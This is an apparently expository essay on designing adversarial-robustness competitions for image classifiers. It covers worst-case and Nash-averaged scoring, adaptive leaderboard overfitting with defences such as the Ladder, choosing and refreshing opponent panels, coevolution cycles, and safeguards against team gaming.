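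A weakness of taking the minimum is that a single attack can decide a model's score. Under the 2017 rules, a team that wrote an attack to damage one rival could take at most 0.69 points from it, but under the worst-case or all-or-nothing rule it could take nearly all of the rival's score. The contest is meant to reward attacks that exploit real flaws, but if an attack works by crashing the rival's program, the result depends on how the harness treats failures.

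A copy can also affect a minimum indirectly when the panel has only five places, by taking one from a different kind of attack.

### Nash averaging

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to keep averages while removing the influence of copies. In its example of the problem, three programs average 86, 85 and 84 points over three tasks. Adding a slight variant of the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the ranking.

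Their remedy, Nash averaging, finds unequal weights for the tasks by treating the results table as a game. In this kind of contest, one player chooses a mix of models to maximize accuracy, and the other chooses a mix of attacks to minimize it. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own mix. A model's Nash average is its accuracy against the equilibrium mix of attacks. If several mixes qualify, the method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most even spread.

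In the example, the model player chooses Y, which guarantees 60% against every attack. The attack player must put at least half the weight on attack 3, since otherwise X would average more than 60% and the model player would switch to it. The most even mix that satisfies this puts 50% on attack 3 and 25% on each of attacks 1 and 2. X and Y then tie at 60%, and Z scores 40%.

With one copy of attack 3, the original and the copy get 25% each and no score changes. Balduzzi and colleagues aimed for this behaviour, and they state as a theorem that copies make no difference. In this example, however, a second copy lowers X's score to 52%, the same as its plain average, because the most even mix now gives each of the five attacks 20%, and attack 3 and its copies together have 60%. Their proof shows that the old equilibria remain equilibria after copying, but when there are several, the entropy rule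 can pick a different one.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, identify the same weakness in entropy. If a player has two options and one is duplicated, the most even mix gives that option and its copy a combined two-thirds of the weight, up from half. They replace ordinary entropy with a version that accounts for similarity between options, so identical options count as one.

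Copies aside, Nash averaging has other drawbacks for a contest:

- **It can ignore most of the evidence.** In the example, all the weight on the model side goes to Y. Each attack fools Y on two images out of five, so all three attacks tie, even though attack 3 is far better than the others against X. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes a similar criticism, that the method may assess programs on only a few of the available tasks.
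- **It produces ties.** All models with positive weight in the equilibrium get the same score. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 players on 54 Atari video games, a human tied for first place with the best programs. That may be a fair description of the evidence, but it is awkward when there is one first prize.
- **Small changes in the results can cause large changes in the weights.** In one of their examples, the weight jumps from an even split between two players to one player alone. In a contest, the measured accuracies always contain some error, and a few images could cause such a jump.
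- **The organiser loses control.** If one kind of attack matters more in practice, the method has no place to record this.

The organiser also has to decide what counts as a task. If each attack on each image is a separate task, the attack player can put all the weight on a case that defeats every model. In the example, attack 3 fools all three models on image 5, so every model would score zero.

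### Successors to Nash averaging

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to games with more than two players and to games in which one player's gain need not be another's loss. The method finds the equilibrium that players have the least reason to leave. It rates each option by how much a player would gain or lose by switching to it, so the best possible rating is zero. In the example, this puts all the weight on attack 3 and rates Y at 0, Z at −20 percentage points and X at −40. The ranking and the gaps between models are the same as in worst-case scoring, and adding copies of an attack doesn't change them.

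Marris and colleagues applied their ratings to 2024 results from LiveBench, a set of 18 tasks for language models, and four models tied for first place. They argue that when different models are best at different tasks, breaking such a tie requires extra assumptions. They also criticise the direct contest between models and tasks because it scores models on the hardest tasks. Their alternative compares two models at a time and gives more weight to tasks on which they differ. In a robustness contest, this method would give no weight to an attack that defeats every model equally, although users would want to know about it.

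*Nash without Numbers* (2026) extends the approach by calculating an equilibrium from grades instead of raw scores. In its Atari experiment, each program gets one of four grades on each game, depending on which quarter of the results its score falls in. This could help an organiser whose attacks produce distances on very different scales. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) extends the approach to find a separate set of winners for each context. An organiser could treat each limit on the size of the change as a context, but would still need a rule for awarding a single prize.

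Equilibrium weights add little when scoring models, because the worst-case and all-or-nothing rules already ignore exact copies and are much easier to explain to entrants. They are more useful for scoring attacks, where both contests used formulas whose results can change when copies are added. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tests ranking methods by adding eight clones to a group of eight programs and then looking at the order of the originals. An organiser can first try a similar, simpler check on the results of a development round, by duplicating a few models and seeing whether the leading attacks change places.

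## Scoring submissions continuously

In the Adversarial Vision Challenge, teams could submit a model or an attack at any time. The organisers tested it against the current top five opponents on 200 validation images and posted its score on a public leaderboard. Brendel and colleagues' proposal allowed one submission per track every 24 hours, but the actual contest allowed five. Over 106 days, a team could therefore collect up to 530 scores per track instead of 106. Most made far fewer submissions, as the 511 participants averaged about six each.

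The 2017 contest instead had three optional development rounds, on 1 August, 1 September and 15 September, before the final deadline of 1 October. Kurakin and colleagues ran all submissions at each deadline.

| | 2017 development rounds | 2018 rolling leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Scores per team and track before the final | Up to 3 | Up to 530 |
| Wait for a score | Until the next deadline, up to a month | No deadline, but up to 25 hours of computing on one graphics processor |
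| Opponents | All working submissions | Five |
| Images | 1,000 that entrants already had | 200 validation images |
| Organisers' work | Three large evaluations | A service that runs for months, plus periodic tests of all submissions |

Entrants in 2017 had the images from the start, so the scores gave them no new information about the images. The scores did show how a submission fared against its rivals, and sometimes gave hints about how it worked. Takuya Akiba's team at Preferred Networks recalls that, before the contest ended, other entrants noticed its attack's unusually short run time, which was a clue that the attack didn't use repeated gradient steps.

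Three rounds were enough for steady progress, and the best submissions increased their lead over the organisers' baselines each time. But teams could react to their rivals only three times. Continuous scoring in 2018 let them test new ideas within days, which suited the organisers' aim of having models and attacks adapt to each other. It also created a much greater risk that entrants would fit their programs to the 200 images.

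### How repeated scores mislead

Suppose a team blurs its input images slightly more and its model's score rises from 1.60 to 1.63. The score is a median, so a few images near the middle of the list can cause such a rise by chance. The team keeps the change and tries another. After fifty such decisions, the model may contain many adjustments that help on these 200 images but not on others.

Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting. Each submission depends on earlier scores, so the images no longer provide an independent test. A team can inflate its score by picking the luckiest of many versions, and can inflate it much further by combining the lucky parts of several.

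*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack that does this. For example, a contest might ask for yes-or-no labels for 200 pictures and keep the right answers secret. An entrant can ignore the pictures and toss a coin for each label, which gets about 100 labels right, give or take 7. The entrant sends in many such submissions, keeps those that got more than 100 right, and takes a majority vote of these for each picture. The kept submissions average nearly 106 correct labels, so each vote is right about 53% of the time, and the majority of many such votes is right much more often.

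Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, also used the unlucky submissions, by reversing all their answers. With 1,000 images, this raised the score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. For *k* submissions and *n* images, the expected score is approximately Φ(√(2*k*/π*n*)), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. This gives the following scores for a program whose true accuracy is 50%:

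| Submissions | 200 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54% | 51% |
| 106 (one a day) | 72% | 55% |
| 530 (five a day) | 90% | 60% |

Entrants in a robustness contest submit programs instead of lists of labels, so they would need a different version of the attack. Allouah and Duchi built one for language-model leaderboards in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026). Each early submission uses a random rule to choose which of two existing models answers each question, and the final submission follows the majority of the rules that scored well.

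An image classifier could do the same by containing two networks and choosing between them using a coarse fingerprint of the picture, such as which regions are brighter than average. It would still be stateless and deterministic, as the 2018 rules required. Suppose the contest scores accuracy, each network is right on half of the 200 images, and exactly one of the two is right on 80 of them. With 530 submissions, the entrant could raise the score from 50% to about 69% without doing any better on new images. An adversarial attack might change the fingerprint, so the gain could be smaller.

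### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to show a new score only when it clearly beats the old one. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works on error rates between 0 and 1:

1. The organiser chooses a step size η, such as 0.05.
2. When a submission arrives, the program calculates its error rate on the hidden images.
3. If this is lower than the team's displayed error rate by more than η, the program rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and displays it.
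4. Otherwise the program displays the old number again.

If a team's displayed error is 40% and its next submissions have errors of 37%, 36% and 33%, it sees 40%, 40% and 35%. An error rate can fall by 5 points at most 20 times, so the team sees only about 20 new numbers however often it submits. This limits how much its later submissions can depend on the hidden images. After *k* submissions scored on *n* images, the Ladder satisfies

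probability that the displayed error is off by more than ε + η ≤ exp(−2ε²*n* + (1/η + 2) × ln(4*k*/η) + 1)

Here "off" means different from the true error rate of the team's best submission so far. The first term in the exponent reflects the usual benefit of more images. The second comes from the number of possible feedback histories, which grows as the steps get smaller. With the best choice of η, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to *n*^(−1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the coin-tossing attack causes an error that grows with √(*k*/*n*), while the Ladder's bound depends on *k* only through a logarithm.

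In a simulation with 4,000 labels, an ordinary leaderboard increasingly overstated the attacker's result, while the Ladder stayed within the range expected by chance. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions to a real contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. The Ladder's ranking was nearly the same as Kaggle's, so using it would have done honest entrants little harm.

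That test used a version that sets its own step size: it requires an improvement larger than the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the old best. Zheng found a way to exploit this rule. If a submission changes just two labels and corrects both, its error falls by 2/*n*, but the required improvement is only about 1.4/*n*. An entrant can therefore climb the leaderboard by changing two labels at a time. This doesn't work when the step size is fixed.

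### Adding noise to the scores

Whenever the Ladder announces an improvement, it gives a score close to the measured one. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) proved that the error of any leaderboard that does this can shrink no faster than about *n*^(−1/3). Hardt's Shaky Ladder adds random noise both when it compares a submission with the old best and when it publishes a new score. Its error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−0.4), apart from logarithmic factors. Going from 200 images to 5,000 would divide the Shaky Ladder's error by 3.6 and the Ladder's by 2.9.

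In Hardt's simulations, noise of about three times the ordinary sampling error mostly neutralised a majority-vote attack. For a model with 50% accuracy, that much noise is about 11 percentage points with 200 images and 2 with 5,000. Few entrants would find a score useful if it could easily be off by 11 points.

LadderBoot, a bootstrapped variant, uses less noise. Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, designed it after breaking the Ladder on a small data set. They submitted models that each used one variable and noted the last one to improve the displayed score. They kept that variable, tried adding each of the others, and repeated this ten times. The variables had no connection with the answers, but the displayed error fell to about 0.4 while the true error was about 1.

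LadderBoot draws a random sample of the test cases with replacement, calculates the score on it, repeats this a few times and publishes the average. It does this even when a submission brings no improvement, so the entrant can't easily tell which submission moved the score. Ten repetitions worked much better than 1,000, because averaging many samples removes the noise. With 200 images and 50% accuracy, ten repetitions give noise of about 1.1 percentage points. An entrant could still remove this noise by submitting the same program many times and averaging the scores, so Chaibub Neto and colleagues recommend rejecting duplicates or limiting submissions. They give no error bound for the method.

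### The guarantees at contest size

The table below applies the published formulas to a team that makes 530 submissions. It shows how far the displayed accuracy could be from the true accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence and the most favourable step size.

| Method | 200 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scores, all submissions fixed in advance | 16 | 3 |
| Ladder, Blum and Hardt's formula | 61 | 20 |
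| Ladder, Zheng's formula, one account | 50 | 15 |
| Ladder, Zheng's formula, five accounts | 76 | 25 |
| Shaky Ladder, with the settings in Hardt's proof | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The Ladder's guarantee is worthless at 200 images because it is no tighter than that of a leaderboard that shows 50% for everybody, which is never off by more than 50 points. Even at 5,000 images, the guarantee allows an error larger than the gaps between most of the leading teams in 2017. Hardt's formula gives an error above 100 points at 5,000 images, though Hardt chose its settings to prove the theorem, not for practical use.

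Zheng's rule of thumb is 1,000 images for a precision of 10 points and a million for 1 point, but it leaves out the constants. With 530 submissions, the full formula requires about 16,000 images for 10 points and 14 million for 1 point.

These are worst-case guarantees, and the Ladder may do much better in practice. Zheng knew of no attack that causes errors as large as the formula allows. The case for using the Ladder in a contest of this size therefore depends on experiments rather than the theorems.

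### When the opponents change

All these methods assume that a submission's true score is fixed. In the 2018 contest, a model's score also depended on which five attacks it faced, and the organisers changed them twice. Suppose a model scores 1.7 against the first five attacks and 1.2 against stronger ones that replace them. The Ladder never lowers a team's displayed result, so it would keep showing 1.7 even if the team then improved the model to 1.5 against the new attacks.

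An organiser can fix this by restarting the Ladder whenever the opponents change and rescoring only each team's best submission. But a restart gives every team a new set of steps. If the images stay the same, three successive panels of opponents count as three accounts in Zheng's formula, which raises the error bound to about 66 points with 200 images and 21 with 5,000. Replacing the images at each restart avoids this increase.

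The 2018 scoring formula also needs a different test for improvement, because it uses median distances and the standard Ladder works with averages. Chaibub Neto and colleagues developed a version of the Ladder for other kinds of score. It repeatedly reweights the test cases at random and checks how often the new submission beats the old one. For an attack's score, the organiser should reweight whole images rather than individual distances, because the 1,000 distances come from only 200 images.

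Organisers might also want to publish a model's result against each opponent separately to help entrants find weaknesses, but Allouah and Duchi's results suggest caution. On four language-model leaderboards, they compared revealing only new records in the overall score with revealing the results on each task for any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. Their attack produced a submission that ranked first on the reused questions but not on new ones in 49% of trials with overall scores and 95% with task scores. The attack used at least 2,048 submissions, far more than the 2018 quota allowed.

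### How much overfitting happens in practice

Kaggle shows a public leaderboard during a contest and then ranks entrants on separate private data, as *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes. Comparing the public and private scores shows how inaccurate the public ones were. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of over a hundred Kaggle contests that found little evidence of severe overfitting.

Research on ImageNet is similarly reassuring. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 11–14% when researchers tested models on newly collected pictures, mostly because the new pictures differed from the old ones. The models' ranking hardly changed, according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025). One explanation, which *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) supports, is that different models make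 many of the same mistakes. Their scores then rise and fall together, so one model is less likely to get ahead by luck.

Small test sets give more cause for concern:

- *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) analyses one entry in a contest whose public leaderboard used 103 images. Changes that raised the public score by more than about 0.01 tended to help on the private data too. A gain of 0.003 pointed in the right direction only 60–70% of the time.
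- In a puzzle-solving contest on Kaggle, the author of *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) got a best private score of 0.860 from a submission that scored 0.844 in public. A rival program with 0.856 in public fell to 0.832.
- *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a submission that scored 45.45 in public and 63.64 in private, which would have put it above several with public scores 18 points higher. These scores equal five and seven out of eleven, so the difference may come from just two test cases.

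Some of these reversals arise by chance in small samples rather than from adaptive overfitting. Either way, a team that trusts the public score may enter the wrong version in the final. A contest with 200 validation images is closer to these cases than to ImageNet, which has 50,000. Entrants in 2018 also had a reason to seek a high leaderboard rank for its own sake, since AIcrowd advertised $250 in computing credits for each of the top 20 teams per track on 28 September.

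### Choosing the safeguards

A submission quota is the simplest protection and also limits computing costs. Chaibub Neto and colleagues' attack on the Ladder needed almost 10,000 submissions, which would take more than five years at five a day. The coin-tossing attack needs far fewer, so raising the quota from one a day to five mattered, at least for teams that used their full allowance. But quotas slow honest development, and a team can evade them by opening more accounts.

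Rounding scores helps only if it is coarse. Blum and Hardt say their attack still works if the organiser rounds scores to anything finer than about 1/√*n*, which is 7 percentage points for 200 images. Rounding that coarsely would produce many ties. Hiding the scores and showing only exact ranks isn't safe either. Zheng describes an entrant with two accounts who changes one label at a time and watches whether one account overtakes the other. This reveals all the answers in about as many submissions as there are images.

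Delaying the scores stops methods like this, where each submission depends on the last result. It does nothing against the coin-tossing attack, because the entrant can prepare all the random submissions in advance and needs the scores only at the end. The delay also deprives honest teams of the quick feedback that a rolling leaderboard is meant to provide.

Fresh images address the cause. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) notes that collecting new data each time was once the only known safe approach, but it is expensive. Brendel and colleagues planned for 4,500 secret images, but in their final report they reported only 600, too few for two refresh rounds of 200 and a final round of 500 without repeats. And if every submission were scored on new images, the scores of two equally good models with 50% accuracy would typically differ by about 5 points.

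A sensible compromise is to replace the validation images whenever the opponents change and rescore each team's best submission on the new set. With three sets of 200 images and one submission a day, a team would get about 35 scores per set. The coin-tossing attack would then reach about 63%, compared with 90% under the 2018 quota and a single set. This requires 400 more images but no extra rescoring, since the organisers have to rescore submissions whenever the opponents change. They could also easily add the Ladder with a fixed step size, provided that the steps are small enough for entrants to see real progress.

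## Choosing and refreshing the top opponents

A top-k panel consists of the k highest-ranked opponents, such as the top five on the 2018 leaderboard. The organisers kept each panel fixed for several weeks, then chose a new one in a refresh round.

### How the 2018 panels changed

There were no submissions at the start, so the organisers filled the panels with baselines, example programs whose code they had published. Brendel and colleagues list five untargeted baseline attacks: two only added random noise, one was a shortened Boundary Attack, and two transferred images from the same classifier. They list only three baseline models, so the first attacks may have faced fewer than five models.

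For each refresh, the organisers closed submissions for 72 hours and ran models and attacks against each other on new secret images, dropping the weaker ones in stages. The five best models and five best attacks became the new top opponents. The organisers then re-scored all submissions against them on the 200 validation images and updated the leaderboard.

Re-scoring 100 models and 100 attacks, each against five opponents on 200 images, requires 200,000 runs of one attack against one model on one image. This would take up to 93 days on one graphics processor. In their proposal, Brendel and colleagues planned to count only each team's newest submission in a refresh. Re-scoring all of the roughly 3,000 submissions teams eventually made would have required 15 times as much computation.

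The proposal calls for refreshes every two weeks in some passages and every four weeks in another. It sets aside eight batches of secret images for these rounds, which fits the two-week plan. AIcrowd also told entrants to expect new opponents every two weeks. But the organisers ran two refreshes in 106 days, so a panel lasted about five weeks on average.

Frequent refreshes keep the opponents up to date and give entrants less time to tune their programs against any one set. But if submissions close for three days every two weeks, entrants can't submit for about a fifth of the contest, compared with 6% under the schedule the organisers followed.

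### Scores that depend on each other

A model's score depends on which attacks are in the top five, and the attacks' places there depend on which models are in the top five. Brendel and colleagues acknowledge this circularity but argue that it doesn't affect the final round, which starts by testing all models against all attacks. Their refresh rounds started the same way.

An organiser with less money might skip that test and promote the attacks and models currently at the top of the leaderboard. The invented example below shows how this can go wrong. It gives the size of the smallest change each attack finds, which we assume is the same for every image.

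| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model R | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Model S | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Suppose k = 1, and the first panel consists of model R and attack 1. At each refresh, the organiser promotes the model with the highest score and the attack with the lowest score against the old panel.

| Panel | R's score | S's score | Attack 1's score | Attack 2's score | Next panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
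| R and attack 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | R and attack 2 |
| R and attack 2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | S and attack 2 |
| S and attack 2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | S and attack 1 |
| S and attack 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | R and attack 1 |

After four refreshes the panel is back where it started, and the cycle repeats forever even though nobody has changed a program. With k = 2, both attacks face both models and the panel never changes. Under the 2018 formulas, R then beats S by 1.2 to 1.0, and attack 2 beats attack 1 with the lower score, 1.85 to 2.0.

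A panel of two works here only because it includes every opponent. If each of the four programs had an exact copy, the panel could consist of attack 1 and its copy, and the cycle would return. With k = 3, the panel would have to include the other kind of attack, which is enough to stop the cycle.

Testing every classifier against every attack also stops the cycle, because the new panel then depends only on which programs are in the contest. The leaderboard is still unreliable between refreshes. For example, if the panel is R and attack 2, S scores well above R on the leaderboard, even though R is harder to fool when both attacks are available.

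The same cycle appears in competitive coevolution, where two populations of programs evolve by competing. Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, simulated 100 predators and 100 prey for 100 generations. Predators that chased could catch prey that sat still by a wall, but fast-moving prey escaped them. Predators that waited for prey to come close could catch the fast prey, but never got near prey that sat still. In the best of ten runs, fast-moving prey appeared in generation 21, died out 15 generations later, and came back in generations 58 and 98.

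Human entrants can remember what they tried last month, so they should be less prone to this than simulated robots. With only two refreshes, the 2018 panels could not have completed a four-step cycle. But entrants still have a reason to drop a protection that the current panel doesn't test, especially if the protection lowers accuracy elsewhere.

### How many opponents to use

Adding opponents makes every score take longer to compute. The table below uses the 2018 limits, with 200 images and up to 90 seconds per image for each attack. The third column gives the chance that a panel drawn at random from the strong attacks includes none that use some unusual method, assuming a fifth of all strong attacks use it.

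| k | Maximum computing time per score | Chance of missing the unusual method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 80% |
| 5 | 25 hours | 33% |
| 10 | 50 hours | 11% |
| 20 | 100 hours | 1% |

The real chance of missing a method is probably higher, because similar attacks tend to get similar scores and reach the top together. The three best untargeted attacks of 2018 all started with adversarial images made against other classifiers and differed mainly in how they used their queries afterward.

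Selection mistakes also matter less with a larger panel. Measured scores contain some luck, so the second-best attack may well come first in a refresh round. If k is 1, every model then faces the wrong opponent for weeks, whereas if k is 5, the most likely mistake is to swap the fifth and sixth attacks, which does much less harm.

Small panels are also easier to tune against. At five submissions a day, a team could collect about 175 scores against the same five opponents before the next refresh. Tuning is easiest when the opponents are public, as the first panel was, because anyone could download the baseline models and study their gradients without using up queries. The baselines remained useful later. Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl took second place in the targeted track with an attack that got its gradients from two of the organisers' baselines, while many rivals had carefully trained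 their own models.

A large k has a further drawback for scoring attacks. Brendel and colleagues wanted attacks to concentrate on the hardest models, but a panel of 20 would include many easier ones, and the median would depend partly on those. An organiser could reasonably use a smaller k for scoring attacks than for scoring models.

A panel of the same size can also cover more if its members complement each other. Suppose attack A fools a leading model on 100 of 200 images, and attack B fools it on 95 of those 100. Attack C fools it on only 40, but A and B miss all of them. The two highest-scoring attacks, A and B, together fool the model on 100 images, while A and C fool it on 140.

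Rosin and Belew (1997), in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, proposed choosing opponents like this, a method they called shared sampling. It takes the strongest opponent first and then adds others that do well where the first did badly. Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, tested shared sampling and two of Rosin and Belew's other methods on Go. With all three methods, their networks needed an average of 7 generations to beat the existing program gnugo. Without shared sampling, they needed 20. The test was easy, since gnugo was apparently not designed for the small boards they used. It measured how fast the networks learned, but not whether entries were ranked correctly, which a contest organiser also cares about.

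### Comparing scores across a refresh

Model R's score in the example falls from 3.0 to 1.2 when attack 2 replaces attack 1, although the model hasn't changed. One side's progress can hide the other's, which coevolution researchers call the Red Queen effect. A real model whose score stays at 1.5 through three panels may have improved a lot, because its opponents probably have too.

Re-scoring everybody after a refresh makes the current leaderboard consistent, but its scores still can't be compared with last month's. Organisers should at least save the old leaderboard and label every score with the panel that produced it.

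Overlapping panels also help. Suppose three of the five attacks stay on the panel after a refresh, and the organiser also publishes each model's score against those three alone. Before the refresh, a team's model scores 1.7 overall and 1.9 against those three. After the refresh, the team submits a new version that scores 1.5 overall and 2.1 against the same three. The new version is better against those three, and its overall score is lower because of the two new attacks.

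An overlap also saves computing time. If the validation images stay the same, the organiser can reuse the results for the three old opponents and run only the two new ones, which cuts the computation for re-scoring by 60%. But an organiser who replaces the images at each refresh to prevent overfitting has to run all five opponents again, and the comparison with earlier scores becomes less exact. Keeping three places for old opponents can also exclude a strong new attack.

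A fixed reference panel avoids that problem because it doesn't take up places on the main panel. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) describes how Noble and Watson did this with evolving poker players. They wrote a few strategies by hand, not especially good ones, and used them unchanged as a yardstick for every generation.

A robustness contest could measure entries against the baselines. Results against the baselines should not count towards the ranking, because entrants already have their code and would tune their programs to beat them. Some of the baselines also need to be strong. Random noise has little effect on a good model, so the two noise attacks among the 2018 baselines would be a poor test of the leading models.

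After the contest, organisers can measure progress more directly. Nolfi and Floreano tested the best robot of each generation against the best opponents of every generation, which they call a master tournament. Brendel and colleagues ran a similar test on a small scale, with the three winning models and two baseline models facing both the first panel of attacks and the five winning attacks. The winning models withstood both groups better than the baseline models did, and the winning attacks found smaller changes than the first panel had, so both sides had improved. A full master tournament of three panels would have at most 15 models and 15 attacks. On 200 images that makes 45,000 pair-images, less than a quarter of the work of one re-scoring.

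### The hall of fame

Evolving programs can lose the ability to beat an opponent they no longer meet. To prevent this, Rosin and Belew kept a "hall of fame" of the best program from each earlier generation, and tested new programs against it and current opponents. They developed the method on the games Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe.

The evidence for the hall of fame is mostly favourable. In Lubberts and Miikkulainen's Go experiment, removing it raised the number of generations needed from 7 to 12. Removing either of the other two methods, shared sampling and extra credit for beating opponents that few others could beat, did more harm. They also report Rosin's earlier finding that a random sample from the hall of fame works as well as a carefully chosen one, so the computation need not grow as the hall does.

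In their first experiment, Nolfi and Floreano tested each robot against the best opponents of the previous ten generations, and the cycle still appeared. When they drew the ten opponents from all earlier generations, the robots kept their strategies for longer and refined them. The robots' results against opponents from the whole run rose steadily.

The advantage disappeared when the prey also had cameras. Ordinary coevolution now produced steady progress, and its robots tended to beat those evolved with the hall of fame, though results varied a lot between runs. Nolfi and Floreano suggest that as the hall fills up with old opponents, there is less pressure to beat the current ones.

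*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) compared the hall of fame with three other methods in a newer predator-and-prey simulation, with ten long runs of each. The hall of fame led to progress in the long run, with some setbacks. A version that collected champions from ten separate populations did significantly better, probably because the champions were more varied. The best method used no archive. It evolved robots against a few opponents and kept a new robot only if it also did better against a larger set that included opponents it had not met.

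Defenses against old attacks are less easily lost in a contest than in an evolving population, because an old attack can win back its place on the panel at the next refresh. But if only each team's newest submission counts, an attack disappears when its author replaces it, and a model could then drop its protection against that attack without lowering its score. Keeping former panel attacks in a hall of fame and reusing some of them prevents this. For example, adding two at random to a panel of five takes only 40% more computation to score a model. After the two refreshes of 2018, the hall would have held at most ten attacks.

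The drawback that Nolfi and Floreano describe depends on the scoring formula. Their robots earned a point for each opponent they beat, so a win over an old opponent counted as much as a win over a new one. Under the 2018 formula for models, an outdated attack affects a model's score only if it finds something that the current attacks miss, so including old attacks doesn't reduce the benefit of resisting current ones.

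This isn't true for attacks, whose scores pool the distances for all panel models. If five old, weak models joined five strong ones, half of the distances would come from easy targets, and a good median would be weak evidence of success against the strong models. Organisers should therefore leave old models out of the attacks' main score.

### Holding back a strong entry

Once an attack joins the panel, it affects the score of every new model, and rival teams can adjust their models until their scores recover. If a team keeps an attack secret until after the last refresh, its rivals will not have tuned their models against it. With two evenly spaced refreshes, the last one would come about five weeks before the deadline.

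A team that withholds an entry gets no scores to guide improvements. But under the proposal's newest-submission rule, a team could have got scores for its best attack and still kept it out of the refresh. It could have tested the attack for weeks, submitted a much weaker one just before the freeze, and put the strong one back three days later. Only the weak attack would have counted in the refresh. An organiser can prevent this by counting each team's highest-scoring submission since the last refresh, which still leaves one entry per team.

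It is harder to stop a team from withholding its best program until the end. Prizes during the contest give teams a reason to submit their best work earlier. AIcrowd's computing credits in September did this to some extent, but with 20 winners per track, a strong team could probably have won credits with its second-best program. A small prize for each place on a new panel would be a better incentive, because a team could win it only by letting its program become an opponent.

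Late entries do little damage to the final ranking, since the final round includes them too. An attack nobody has seen before is arguably a better test of a model. Late entries mainly hurt the other entrants, who spend the contest improving their programs against weaker opponents than they could have had.

### Entering both tracks

AIcrowd invited teams to take part as attackers, defenders or both, and two teams reached the top three on both sides in 2018. Petuum-CMU won the model track and the targeted attack track and came third in the untargeted one. Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann won the untargeted track and came third in the other two. Nothing suggests that either team gained an improper advantage, but a team that enters both sides has more influence with a panel of five opponents than it would in a large field.

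A team gains an advantage over its rivals if its attack is on the panel but does not threaten its own model. If the five attacks are equally strong and succeed on different images, each finds the smallest change on about a fifth of the images, so the team's model gets a larger distance on that fifth. With ten attacks, the share falls to about a tenth. On a panel of five, the team's attack also keeps out the sixth-best attack, which might have threatened the team's model.

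The advantage can be larger in the other direction. If a team's model is on the panel, the team's attack can carry a copy of that model and calculate the gradients directly, as in a white-box attack. It may then find a tiny change that fools the model for each of the 200 images. The sizes of these changes make up a fifth of the distances in the attack's score, and they shift the median just as clean errors on a fifth of the images would. The attack's score is then the 37.5th percentile of its distances against the other four models, while a rival attack is scored on its 50th.

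Neither effect requires bad intent, because teams reuse their own tools. Rony and Hafemann trained their model on images from one of the two gradient-based methods in their own attack. Petuum-CMU reports building attacks on classifiers it had trained with the same method as its winning model. This may have made the attacks unusually effective against that model, which would help the team in the attack tracks but hurt it in the model track.

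The simplest remedy is never to score a program against one from the same team. If a team has an attack on the panel, its model is scored against the sixth-best attack instead. This takes no extra computing time, though the replacement will usually be slightly weaker. A team could still get around the rule by registering under two names. Organisers can look for this by checking the refresh results for an attack that does well against most models but unusually badly against one. Such a result is only a reason to read the code, since the model may just be good at resisting that kind of attack.

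## Fixed panels, hidden panels and standing prizes

An organiser can also fix the panel of opponents before anyone enters. No team can then get its own program onto the panel, and scores from different months are directly comparable. But entrants can study fixed opponents for as long as the contest lasts, so several organisers have kept a second set secret.

### Known models, then secret ones

TSAIL, the 2017 winner, and Alibaba's security group ran such a contest alongside CVPR 2021, a computer-vision conference. It accepted only attacks, which had white-box access to the models. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2021) describe its three stages in *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition*:

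| Stage | Who took part | Models | Images from each collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Everyone, more than 1,600 teams | 15 known models | 1,000 |
| Second | Top 100 teams | 15 secret models | The same 1,000 |
| Final | Top 20 teams, with two attacks each | The same 15 secret models | 10,000 |

In each set of 15, thirteen models classified CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and two classified ImageNet. An attack's score was the share of images it made a model misclassify, averaged over the 15 models.

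Entrants could not see the secret models, so they could not tune their attacks to those models beforehand, but an attack could still calculate a secret model's gradients while it ran.

This secrecy prevents a simple form of cheating, because adversarial images computed in advance would be useless against new models. In the first stage, the CIFAR-10 images came from a public test set, so an entrant could have spent weeks finding an adversarial version of each image for each known model, then submitted a program that recognised the model and returned the stored image. Thirteen thousand such images, with 3,072 values each, take up only about 40 megabytes.

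The secret stage also tests for over-tuning by teams that aren't cheating. UM-SIAT, which placed second, prepared for it by looking for settings where small changes had little effect on the results, hoping they would also work on new models.

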